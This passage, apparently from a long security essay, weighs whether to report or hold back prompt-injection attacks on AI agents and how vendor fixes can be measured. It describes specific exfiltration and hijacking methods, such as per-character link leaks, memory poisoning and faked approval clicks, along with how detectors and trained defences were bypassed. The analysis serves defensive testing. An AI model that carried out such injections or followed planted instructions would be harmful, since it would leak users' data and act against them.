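These reruns also show why 0.5% can be a misleading figure for Opus 4.5. It is the success rate for people who are still searching for an attack. Once someone has found one, 50% or more is a better estimate, at least under the competition's generous conditions.

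The risk can also fall without a report, because vendors replace their models. In the reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who keeps an attack secret for months should therefore continue testing it on the current version and revise the estimate.

### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals have begun to use prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

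Infosecurity Magazine reports that Forcepoint also found ten injections with aims such as financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. By October, criminals were also using email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages found by the security company Barracuda that were designed to fool both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

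A hidden instruction on a website shows that somebody tried an attack, but not that any agent followed it. A 32% rise could mean many more of these instructions or only a few more, depending on how many there were to begin with. None of these reports covers how often criminals find an attack that a researcher already has.

They do make it harder to argue that nobody is looking. Criminals also share what they find. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that sellers on closed criminal forums offer injection tools by subscription. If one of these sellers finds the holder's attack, many buyers may soon have it, which raises both the chance that someone will use it and the likely number of victims.

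### Estimating the chance for one attack

Without a measured rate for injections, the holder has to consider how easy this particular attack was to find. If someone built it from a published template in an afternoon, other people could do the same. Herr and colleagues point out that when a bug-finding program is widely available, malicious people are more likely to find the same flaw, and this should also hold for programs that search for injections. An attack that took an expert hundreds of attempts, or that depends on unusual knowledge of the product, will probably stay secret for longer.

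The holder could also give six testers the product and tell them what harm to aim for, without showing them the attack. If two of them find a way to cause that harm within a day, the holder should assume that attackers can too. If all six fail, that is only weak evidence that the attack is hard to find, because the true success rate for such testers could still be nearly 40%. The testers have an easier task than attackers in one respect, because they know what to aim for, but a popular product has far more than six people trying to break it.

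## What vendors can fix once they are told

How much a report helps depends on how many attacks the vendor's fix stops and how soon the fix arrives. Suppose the newsletter trick would cost the email assistant's users $50,000 over the next year, with the same risk every day. If the vendor takes three months to make a fix that stops 80% of these attacks, the report saves $30,000. If the vendor blocks the newsletter's exact sentence the next morning and attackers reword it, the report saves very little.

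A vendor can block the attack string, train the model on it, add a detector, close a path that the attack needs, or warn users. Many fixes combine several of these. Blocking the string (a string-level fix) stops one attack or its near copies, while closing a path (a structural fix) removes something that a whole class of attacks needs.

### Blocking the attack string

The assistant's software could discard any email that contains the newsletter's hidden sentence before the model reads it. A programmer can set this up in minutes, and it stops everyone who copies the text unchanged. Forcepoint found that some criminals do reuse text, but an attacker can get past the filter by changing a few words.

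To find out whether a vendor has only blocked the reported string, a tester can rerun it and then try paraphrases. If the original always fails but the paraphrases work as often as it once did, the vendor hasn't fixed the underlying weakness. The tester needs enough attempts to rule out bad luck. If nothing has changed, a string that used to work half the time has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row. For a string that worked only 5% of the time, it would take about 60 straight failures to bring that chance down to even 5%.

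### Training the model on the attack

The vendor can also add the reported attack and variations on it to the examples used to train the model to ignore planted instructions. But the model may only memorise the examples, which Ye and colleagues think is mostly what happens with current defences.

The stock attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way. Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks tailored to the model and succeeded 96% of the time. They also attacked StruQ, another trained defence, and made the model print a chosen word instead of doing its task in every case they tested. Most of these attacks were written to look like instructions from whoever ran the system.

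Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had the same experience with image recognition. Training on a fixed set of doctored pictures gave little protection against new ones. Continually generating fresh attacks against the model during training worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of attack that the developers generated.

OpenAI does something similar for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises its draft. In one attack found this way, a planted email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the attacks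 that worked and released the new version to users. It gave no success rates from before and after this training, so outsiders can't judge how well the training carries over to attacks that the search didn't find. If an outsider's attack still works after such training, a report of it should be especially useful to OpenAI, because it exposes a gap in its own search.

A tester who wants to know what the model learned needs attacks from people who haven't seen the training examples. Some of these attacks should use a different argument from the reported one, and others should aim at a different action. Having both people and programs write them also helps. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants between them succeeded on every scenario.

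### Adding a detector

A detector is a separate program that examines incoming text and blocks anything that resembles an injection. Vendors can add one without changing the model. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, tailored attacks got past three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71%. The program that searched for these attacks had access to each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email normally doesn't. However, human participants with much less feedback also got hundreds of attacks past the detectors.

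One successful attack was a note about a new company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a particular file. Real offices send messages like that, so a detector strict enough to catch the note would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop some of the simpler attacks.

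MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the material, not the user. Tailored attacks beat MELON 76% of the time even when the program that searched for them had no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when it had that information. One of the successful attacks told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising.

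Older work on jailbreaks gives a more hopeful picture of what a vendor can do with a few examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many similar attacks, and trained a detector on the results. This cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same kinds, and more than 15 for a less similar set. So a vendor that receives one attack string can sometimes block a family of similar attacks. The study dealt with direct attacks by users, though, and these figures don't measure how well the detector would hold up against someone determined to beat it.

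The tester should count the ordinary messages a detector blocks as well as the attacks it misses. If the vendor agrees, the tester should also run the same attacks with the detector switched off. An attack that fails only when the detector is on will work again as soon as someone finds wording the detector misses.

### Closing a path the attack needs

The vendor can also limit the agent's actions, for example by blocking images from unknown sites, or have the software check where an instruction came from. These measures work however the attack is worded, as long as ordinary software enforces them without relying on the model.

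A tester can often check such a fix without using an injection. The tester acts as the user and directly asks the agent to do what the attacker wanted, such as sending private data to an outside website. If the software blocks the action even when the model attempts it, no injection will succeed by that route. The tester then has to look for other routes, which is usually harder.

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on several steps, which gave OpenAI several places to break it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown software flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI's team used an injection to get past those protections. The attacker could then control the computer the agent was using for the session and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in. By OpenAI's account, CAISI first thought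 the flaws were harmless, whereas CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that mistake to OpenAI's engineers. Someone who had reported only the software flaws, or only the injection, might have had trouble convincing anyone that the problem mattered.

OpenAI doesn't describe the fix it made within one business day. It probably corrected the software, since retraining a model and checking the result usually takes longer. If so, the takeover would no longer work, but the injection might still make the agent misuse its authorized access.

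### ShadowLeak and the attack that followed it

ShadowLeak was an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search the web and, with permission, read the user's Gmail. The security company Radware reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk*, Radware's researchers say they sent themselves an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to search the inbox for names and addresses and send them to a web address Radware controlled. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the data leave.

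OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the flaw. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, so users may have been protected for a month before Radware heard about the fix. Radware found no evidence that criminals had used the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes adversarial research "as it helps us improve."

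To stop ChatGPT from adding stolen data to a link, as Copilot did in EchoLeak, OpenAI allowed it to open links only exactly as they appeared. Twenty-three days after hearing of the ShadowLeak fix, Radware reported a way round this rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the attacker's email can supply a ready-made link for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. To leak the name "Doe", ChatGPT opens the link for d, then the one for o, then the one for e. It never alters a link, but the attacker's server can read the name from the order of the requests. In case the requests arrive out of order, the attacker can supply separate links for each position in the text. A six-digit login code would need 60 links, ten for each position, and ChatGPT would open six.

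OpenAI had blocked one way of putting data into a web request, but an agent that can choose between an attacker's links can still send information by which one it opens. OpenAI finished a second fix on 16 December, 81 days after the report. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the agent is no longer allowed to open links from emails unless they appear in a well-known public index. This should block links that an attacker has just made up. An attacker who got several of their own pages into the index might be able to use the trick again, so a tester should try that next.

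Radware also bypassed a restriction on ChatGPT's memory, a feature that keeps facts about the user from one chat to the next. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a linked account such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and open Gmail afterwards. An attacker could therefore share a file that made ChatGPT save a memory telling it to follow the instructions in a certain email before answering anything. The user only had to upload the file once.

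### Claude's Chrome extension

Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which has more than three million users, can read pages, click buttons and send email from the user's accounts. *ShadowPrompt*, by the security company Koi, describes how any website could give the extension instructions. The extension accepted a certain kind of message from every subdomain of Claude's website and passed the text to the model as though the user had typed it. One subdomain hosted security puzzles made by another company, Arkose Labs, and an old version of a puzzle let outside websites run code there. A user only had to visit a malicious page for it to send the extension instructions.

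The attacker's text reached the model as the user's own words, so training the model to distrust web pages would do little against this attack. The extension had to check who was sending the text. Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and on 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version that accepts these messages only from the main Claude site. Koi reran the attack three days later and got an "Untrusted origin" error. Anthropic closed the report but reopened it because older versions were still vulnerable. Arkose repaired the puzzle on 19 February, which stopped the attack on those versions too.

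The new check kept out other websites, but Chrome users often install several extensions, and some can run code on the main Claude site. On 27 April, the security company LayerX reported that another extension could use the same kind of message to control Claude, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. Anthropic answered the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the program that accepted the messages in the next version. The version released on 6 May kept that part but required the user to approve more actions. LayerX bypassed the approvals by starting Claude in a mode that acts without asking. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*.

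That month, Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine preset tasks, so another extension could no longer give Claude its own instructions. Three of the tasks read the user's mail, calendar or latest document. On 21 May, another company, Manifold Security, reported that an extension could start any of the nine by faking a click. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in the mode where Claude acts without asking, the task ran immediately. Manifold proposed a one-line check for whether a real person had clicked.

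Anthropic acknowledged this report and a related one the next day, then closed both. It said it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix." The related report concerned a setting in the panel's address that switches off approvals. Anthropic replied that only its own extension sets it, for tasks the user has already told Claude to run unattended. On 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged after eight updates. The Hacker News (2026) independently unpacked the extension and confirmed that both weaknesses remained. There was no patch as of 14 July.

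Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to the Claude program on a computer, had the same weakness. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a browser extension that used Dispatch to make Claude install software on the computer. Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, reported the attack on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of something its own staff had found, and the attack still worked in early November. Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. At about that time, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the help page said that existing users on some plans could keep using it. Removing Dispatch would close this path, but Weizman argues that two other Claude features let extensions do the same thing, though Forever Security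 has not yet published a test of them.

A repair by one vendor doesn't protect the customers of others that have built their products in similar ways. In January 2026, Google fixed a flaw that let extensions control the Gemini assistant in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Forever Security then used the same idea against Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. Microsoft fixed Edge in July. Anyone who reports a structural flaw to one company should consider which other companies' products have it.

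Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection for browsers and AI agents, and so gain from making the danger sound serious. All the attacks were demonstrations, and many required the victim to have installed a malicious or compromised extension. But the most damaging point, that Anthropic closed a report while the code stayed the same, has support beyond Manifold's account because The Hacker News also checked the code.

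### Warning users

A vendor that can't or won't change its product can tell people to be careful. In the safety guidance for its Chrome extension, Anthropic says that prompt injection remains a risk despite the safeguards and advises people to start with sites they trust, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Such advice helps only people who avoid risky sites or switch off a dangerous feature, and the attack works as often as before on everyone else.

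Some warnings are nearly useless because they come too late or leave out necessary instructions. When Claude's panel opens in the mode that acts without asking, a red banner warns that Claude can now take most actions online, but by then the session is already running. The Dispatch help page says that before turning the feature on, people should make sure they know how to disconnect it quickly, but it doesn't explain how.

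Asking the user to approve each action gives more protection, since nothing happens until someone answers. But people who see many such requests may stop reading them, as ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* notes. Sometimes the attacker can also answer for the user. In the Dispatch attack, the malicious extension controlled the web page where the approval buttons appeared, and its code clicked "Allow" every second. LayerX had got past Claude's requests for confirmation by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed."

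A tester can measure how well an approval step works by mixing a harmful request into a day's ordinary ones and counting how many people refuse it. For a written warning, the tester can count how many people change their settings after reading it. Rerunning the injection would not measure how well either one works.

### Whether reporting a single injection achieves much

The mbgsec essay argues that when one injection is blocked, attackers move to another. That objection largely holds if the vendor responds to a report only by adding one more training example.

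However, vendors often do more than that. ShadowLeak used a single email, but OpenAI responded by changing how ChatGPT handles every link. Radware got round the change in less than a month, which counts against the first fix. But the change still blocked the older method of adding data to a link, and the new method needs a separate web request for every character it steals.

The repairs to Claude's Chrome extension also left gaps, but each made an attack harder. Before January, any web page could take control of the assistant. After Koi's report, an attacker needed to run code on the main Claude site, for instance from another extension in the same browser. After LayerX's report, extensions using that route could choose from only nine tasks. Far fewer people can get a malicious extension into a victim's browser than can publish a web page, so Koi's report probably protected many users even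 though the underlying mistake remained.

Evaluators who keep sending reports can have a larger effect. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse and met its staff roughly once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or trained its detectors. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and would have set off many alarms. These were jailbreaks, and UK AISI could see details of the defences that outsiders can't, so someone who reports one injection through a web form shouldn't expect the same result. But even one attack can lead to a big change. CyberScoop reports that a jailbreak found by government testers was so severe that Anthropic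 rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them.

Reporting the newsletter attack could also help, even though no permission setting can make the model mention the contract. The vendor could use ordinary software to list the sender and subject of every new message below the model's summary. The client's email would then be listed on the manager's screen whatever instructions the newsletter contained. A vendor might well think of this only after seeing an attack that hides a message.

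## What an unreported attack measures, and how reporting uses it up

After the vendor of the email assistant releases a fix, its customers will want to know how well the assistant copes with attacks the vendor has never seen. Rerunning the reported attacks can give a badly wrong answer, and running them more times doesn't help.

### A test with 400 attacks

Suppose a group of testers writes 400 different injections for the assistant and runs each one once. Twenty succeed, so the attack success rate is 5%. The testers report all 20. A month later the vendor announces a fix. The testers run the same 400 attacks again, and none of them works.

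If these had been 400 new attacks, the testers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed. But the vendor had seen the 20 that had succeeded and used them to design its fix. Suppose the fix stops all 20, but only half of the comparable attacks the vendor hasn't seen, which the same testers might have written by the same methods. The true success rate for new attacks is then 2.5%, although no attacks succeeded in the retest. With 400 new attacks, the testers would expect about ten successes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 25,000.

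Now suppose the testers divide the 400 attacks at random into two halves before reporting anything, so that each half contains about ten working attacks. They report the working attacks in one half and keep the other half secret as a reserve. The vendor's fix again stops every reported attack and half of the rest. On the retest, none of the 200 attacks in the reported half succeed, while about 5 of the 200 in the reserve do, or 2.5%. The reserve gives the correct success rate for attacks of this kind after the fix, which the testers could not have learned from the attacks they reported.

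To get it, they left ten working attacks unreported while the vendor prepared its fix. The fix happened to stop five of them, but the other five still work against the assistant's users. The vendor also had ten examples to learn from instead of twenty, so its fix may be weaker than it would have been with all of them.

### Why the estimate is so rough

With 5 successes in 200 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. It is wide because so few attacks succeeded. If the true rate is 2.5%, another 200 attacks by the same testers could easily have produced two or eight successes.

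The interval includes 5%, the rate before the fix, so the testers can't rule out from this result alone that the fix did nothing for unseen attacks. They get somewhat stronger evidence by comparing each attack with its own earlier result. Five attacks stopped working and none started working. If the fix had no effect and results changed only by luck, all five changes would be improvements about one time in 32.

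A larger reserve gives a narrower interval but leaves more working attacks unreported. This table assumes 5% of the attacks worked before the fix, and the fix stops half of the ones the vendor hasn't seen.

| Attacks in the reserve | Working attacks kept from the vendor | Still working after the fix | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 0.3% to 8.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 0.8% to 5.7% |
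| 320 | 16 | 8 | 1.1% to 4.9% |
| 800 | 40 | 20 | 1.5% to 3.8% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attacks. If the testers kept 320 of their original 400, the vendor would get only four reports, and a fix made from four examples probably wouldn't stop half of the rest. To keep 800, they would have to write many more attacks and leave 40 working ones unreported.

Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of finding any one of these attacks within three months. If the discoveries are independent, outsiders have a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten attacks, and an 87% chance of finding at least one of 40. Attacks by the same testers tend to resemble each other, so the real chances of finding at least one are probably lower, but someone who finds one may quickly find several.

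### Dividing the attacks fairly

If testers reported the most dangerous attacks and kept the rest for testing, the vendor would look better than it is, because the kept attacks were weaker from the start. Keeping the strongest attacks has the opposite effect.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark made from 194,331 attacks that people wrote while playing an online hacking game. The researchers withheld the 210 strongest, partly to make it harder for model makers to tune their models to the test. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully an attack achieved its aim, the withheld attacks averaged 0.56 across the models and the public ones 0.18. Withholding the strongest attacks keeps the test hard and keeps dangerous text away from criminals. But because the withheld attacks were chosen for their strength, the gap between the two scores doesn't show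 whether a vendor trained on the public ones.

Near copies of an attack can make results on the reserve misleading. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one person succeeded with 63 versions of the same fake control panel. If testers split those at random, the vendor would receive about half, and a filter for that wording would also block most of the versions in the reserve. Results on the reserve would then improve greatly even if the vendor had done nothing about unfamiliar attacks. Testers should therefore put all versions of a template in the same half, and preferably all attacks by the same person.

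This makes the estimate rougher still, because testing 63 versions of one idea adds little to testing one. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks. Even a reserve of several thousand attack strings may contain far fewer independent ideas.

The testers should also keep the attacks that failed. Suppose 40 of the 400 attacks each work half the time and the other 360 never work. The first run gives about 20 successes. If the testers rerun only those 20, about ten will succeed, and the vendor will seem to have halved the problem even if it has changed nothing. If they rerun all 400, they will again get about 20 successes.

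Running each attack several times reduces this kind of noise. Bazinska and colleagues ran each attack five times and published a 95% interval for every model's score. They calculated the interval from differences between runs of the same attacks, so it covers the randomness in a model's answers but not the possibility that other players would have written harder attacks. To check for that, they ranked the models again using different selections of attacks. The order changed little, though attack quality mattered more than their other choices.

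### Attacks of a different kind

A reserve can represent only attacks like those it contains. If all 400 of the testers' attacks are sentences hidden in newsletters, a low success rate is little evidence that the assistant would resist an instruction in a calendar invitation or an image, or an attacker who manipulates it over several messages.

Results can differ widely even between two uses of the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when the model used tools such as email, and 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. They also listed the three most successful strategies for each of tool use, coding and operating a computer. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared on more than one list.

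VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. But when the model operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Someone who kept only coding attacks in reserve would have measured a success rate of zero and learned nothing about the danger to people who let the model control their desktop.

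A success rate based on one try can't by itself predict the result of repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time. In the actual tests, the success rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, presumably because almost no attacks worked on some tasks, while others took only a few tries. The 2.5% from the email assistant's reserve is likewise the share of prewritten attacks that work on one try, so the testers can't use it to calculate how long the assistant would withstand someone who keeps rewriting an attack.

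*PIArena* presents a platform for testing injections and defences, and reports that leading defences have particular trouble when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. The newsletter attack is of this type, since the assistant was already sorting and summarising mail. If most of the attacks in a reserve demand something out of place, such as a bank transfer, the result may overstate how well the assistant resists attacks that stay close to the user's request.

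### Sending the attacks to the vendor

To run an attack on most commercial agents, the testers have to send it to the vendor's servers. In the 400-attack example, the vendor received all 400 texts on the day the testers first tried them, and it receives the reserve again at every retest. The vendor may delete the texts unread or have a system that flags suspicious ones for its security staff, and outsiders usually can't check which.

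The vendor of a commercial product has often already received a held-out attack, but hasn't been told that it is an attack or that it worked. The attack still keeps some of its secrecy, because a vendor with millions of users would have trouble finding ten successful injections in its logs. But a burst of 400 strange newsletters from one account is easier to notice, and a vendor that finds it can see which ones the assistant obeyed.

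The same applies to competitions. Participants made about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and vendors that had switched off their filters at the organisers' request also had reason to expect attacks. The attacks could also leak through participants, who could publish or reuse the ones they wrote.

With an open-weight model, the testers can avoid sending the attacks to anyone by running the model on their own computers.

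### Giving the vendor repeated scores

A vendor can learn about a reserve without seeing any of its attacks if the testers score many versions of its product. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where a leaderboard ranks entries by how well they do on hidden data. Entrants who submit repeatedly may end up fitting their programs to that particular data, so their scores improve more than their programs do.

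Luck alone can produce a misleading score. Suppose the vendor makes 20 versions of the email assistant, all with a true attack success rate of 2.5%, and the testers score each version on their 200 reserve attacks. If the scores vary independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one version will let through two or fewer. The vendor could release that version and advertise a rate of 1% or less. Scores for versions of one product would probably vary less, since the versions have a lot in common, but the best score would still tend to be too good.

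The vendor can also probe the reserve deliberately by submitting two versions that are identical except that one filters out fake control panels. If five attacks succeed without the filter and three succeed with it, the reserve probably contains two attacks of that type.

Competition hosts often respond by rounding the scores or limiting how often people can submit, which Blum and Hardt call poorly understood heuristics. Their own method, the Ladder, updates an entrant's score on the leaderboard only when a new entry beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin. Testers of AI agents could likewise tell the vendor about a new result only when it is clearly better than the last.

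The mathematical guarantee for this method needs far more data than any reserve of attacks is likely to contain. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a leaderboard that uses the Ladder needs roughly this many hidden test items:

M / ε³

Here M is the number of accounts that submit entries and ε is the largest error the host will accept. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, keeping the error within one percentage point takes about a million items for one account and ten million for ten accounts. The guarantee holds even against entrants who try to cheat, and most vendors would do less damage. But testers with 200 attacks can't rely on the guarantee, and are safer scoring only a few versions.

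This matters for the competition's benchmark too, because Dziemian and colleagues offer to evaluate models on the full set of attacks on request. A company that requests one evaluation just before a release learns little about the attacks. If it requests one after every round of training and adjusts the model to improve the score, the score will gradually stop measuring how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

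### When the vendor replaces the model

Even if the attacks stay secret, each result applies only to the version that was tested. According to Google's developer documentation page *Gemini 3 Pro*, Google released the preview model on 18 November 2025 and discontinued it on 26 March 2026. Dziemian announced the competition results, which included a test of that model, on 18 March, eight days before Google discontinued it.

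The testers can run their reserve on the replacement, but an old reserve eventually becomes too easy for models to resist. If only one of the 200 attacks works on the new version, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.01% to 2.8%, and the testers could hardly detect any further improvement. CAISI says a key difficulty in benchmarking models is that they are becoming more robust to known, fixed attacks. A score near zero on an old set may mean only that attackers now use different attacks.

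### The same attacks on two Gemini models

The same attacks can still be informative after a vendor replaces its model. The 2,679 attacks from the competition succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Google had said that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance to prompt injections", but VentureBeat reports that Google gave only improvements relative to earlier models, not absolute success rates. The competition's organisers could provide absolute rates because they had run the same attacks on both models.

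The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because the organisers included 344 of the attacks for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas nobody in the competition had written attacks for Gemini 3 Pro. Without those 344, the older model was still about twice as vulnerable as the newer one, or more. About 1,206 of the 2,679 attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 were among them, about 862 of the other 2,335 worked, or 37%. About 429 attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if none of the 344 was among those, that is 18% of the other 2,335.

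If Google had trained Gemini 3 Pro on these attacks, the drop might mean no more than the 0 out of 400 in the email example. Google probably didn't receive them from the organisers, who shared attacks with partner companies. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as having helped to design the scenarios, but not Google. Google also isn't among the general sponsors of the host's competitions listed in Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, an announcement from autumn 2025.

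However, Google may have had thousands of the competition's attacks in its own logs, because anyone who attacks Gemini sends the text to a model that Google operates. Dziemian and colleagues don't give the competition's dates, so it is unclear whether the attacks could have arrived in time to influence a model released in November 2025. The January 2025 knowledge cutoff listed on the documentation page doesn't rule this out, because companies often continue safety training well after the cutoff.

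Google may also have trained on similar attacks from elsewhere. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025 and sponsored by Google's AI division, Google DeepMind. Participants often inserted fake reasoning to make it appear that the model had already approved a request. Fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy in the later competition. If Google learned from the earlier attacks and what it learned also helped against the later ones, the improvement is real, at least for attacks of that kind.

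The most likely explanation is therefore that Gemini 3 Pro was much better at resisting the kinds of attack that people were using in 2025. Every attack in the set had already beaten at least one model, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often a new attack would succeed. The rerun also can't show how well people would do if they spent three weeks attacking Gemini 3 Pro itself.

### What a reported attack is still good for

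After the testers report an attack, they can keep running it as a regression test, to check that the vendor hasn't undone the fix. Vendors change their agents often, and an update can easily reopen an old hole. The vendor of the email assistant might switch to a cheaper model, or loosen a filter because it was blocking genuine newsletters.

If all 20 reported attacks still fail after an update, the vendor's old repairs are probably intact, though new attacks may work as well as before. If three of the 20 succeed, at least one repair no longer works, and the vendor can run those three on earlier versions to find out which change was responsible.

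As when checking the original fix, the testers need to run each attack enough times to rule out failure by luck.

Regression tests don't have to be secret, so the vendor can run them automatically before every release, and outsiders can run them too. Testers can also report an attack to one company and still use it as a held-out attack for another, as long as nobody passes it on.

In the 400-attack example, the testers may eventually report the ten successful attacks in their reserve. The vendor can then fix the five that still work and add all ten to its regression tests. The testers will have to write new attacks before they can again measure how the assistant handles unfamiliar ones.

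## Choosing between reporting, delay, partial sharing and secrecy

Someone with a working attack can report it at once, report it after running a test, tell the vendor only part of what they know, or keep it secret indefinitely. Reporting is the usual practice in computer security, so anyone who withholds an attack should be able to explain why.

### The argument for withholding an attack

The best argument for withholding has five premises:

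1. Attacks that the vendor has never seen reveal weaknesses that known attacks can't.
2. Reporting an attack destroys its value as an unseen test.
3. The test result will change people's decisions, and those changes will protect more people than a fix would.
4. There is no cheaper way to get the same evidence.
5. The holder may accept the risk on the users' behalf.

The argument fails if any of these is false. The first two are usually close to true, but whether the other three are true depends heavily on the attack.

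A possible objection to the first premise is that a hidden attack string is a poor substitute for skilled attackers, who can adapt to a defence. The holder could therefore report the string and hire people to attack the new version from scratch. That would often be the better test, but its result depends on who the attackers are and how long they try. Fixed, unseen attacks make it easier to compare two versions of a product, as the competition's organisers did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

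The second premise is too strong, because testers can still use a reported string to test other companies' products. They can even retest the same model if the vendor repaired the software without training the model on the string. However, an outsider seldom knows what the vendor did, so a good score after a report is hard to interpret, as in the 400-attack example.

The third premise is false in many real cases. It holds only if somebody is about to make a decision that depends on the test result, because a result protects nobody by itself. If a researcher publishes a success rate a year later, for a model the vendor has already withdrawn, the people who used that model without a fix don't benefit.

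Suppose a hospital group will decide next month whether to let the email assistant send messages for its 50,000 staff without their approval. It will refuse if more than 1% of unseen attacks succeed. If the testers have reported all their attacks, they may measure 0% when 2.5% of unseen attacks would succeed, and the hospital group will go ahead. Keeping some attacks secret for testing could well protect more people here than fixing them earlier. Anyone who keeps attacks secret for this reason should be able to name who is deciding, when, and what score would change their mind.

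### What it costs to replace an attack

Two competitions suggest that new attacks are cheap, which would undermine the fourth premise. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, about $4.60 each. The earlier contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* offered $171,800 and produced about 62,000 successes, about $2.80 each. At those prices, a tester with a small budget could report every attack and buy a new set.

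The full cost is much higher, because prizes pay for only a small part of the work. Participants in the Arena made about 272,000 attempts. If each attempt took two minutes and the participants' time was worth $30 an hour, their labour would be worth about $272,000, or $31 per successful attack, nearly seven times the prize money. The hosts also had to build the scenarios, run the models and judge the results. In the earlier contest, experts from the British and American government institutes ruled on appeals that needed a detailed review.

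The average price is also misleading because many successful attacks were near copies of each other. Someone who spends $4.60 may get the fake control panel attack again with a few words changed. The total for the earlier contest also includes direct injections, which are written as user messages. A tester who needs text to hide in a newsletter can't always use them.

Attacks on the most robust models cost more because people fail more often before they succeed. The Arena's prize money is about 15 cents per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues recorded roughly one success in 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. This table uses those rates and the invented labour price of $1 per attempt from the example above.

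| Model | Attempts per success | Prize money per success | Labour per success |
|---|---|---|---|
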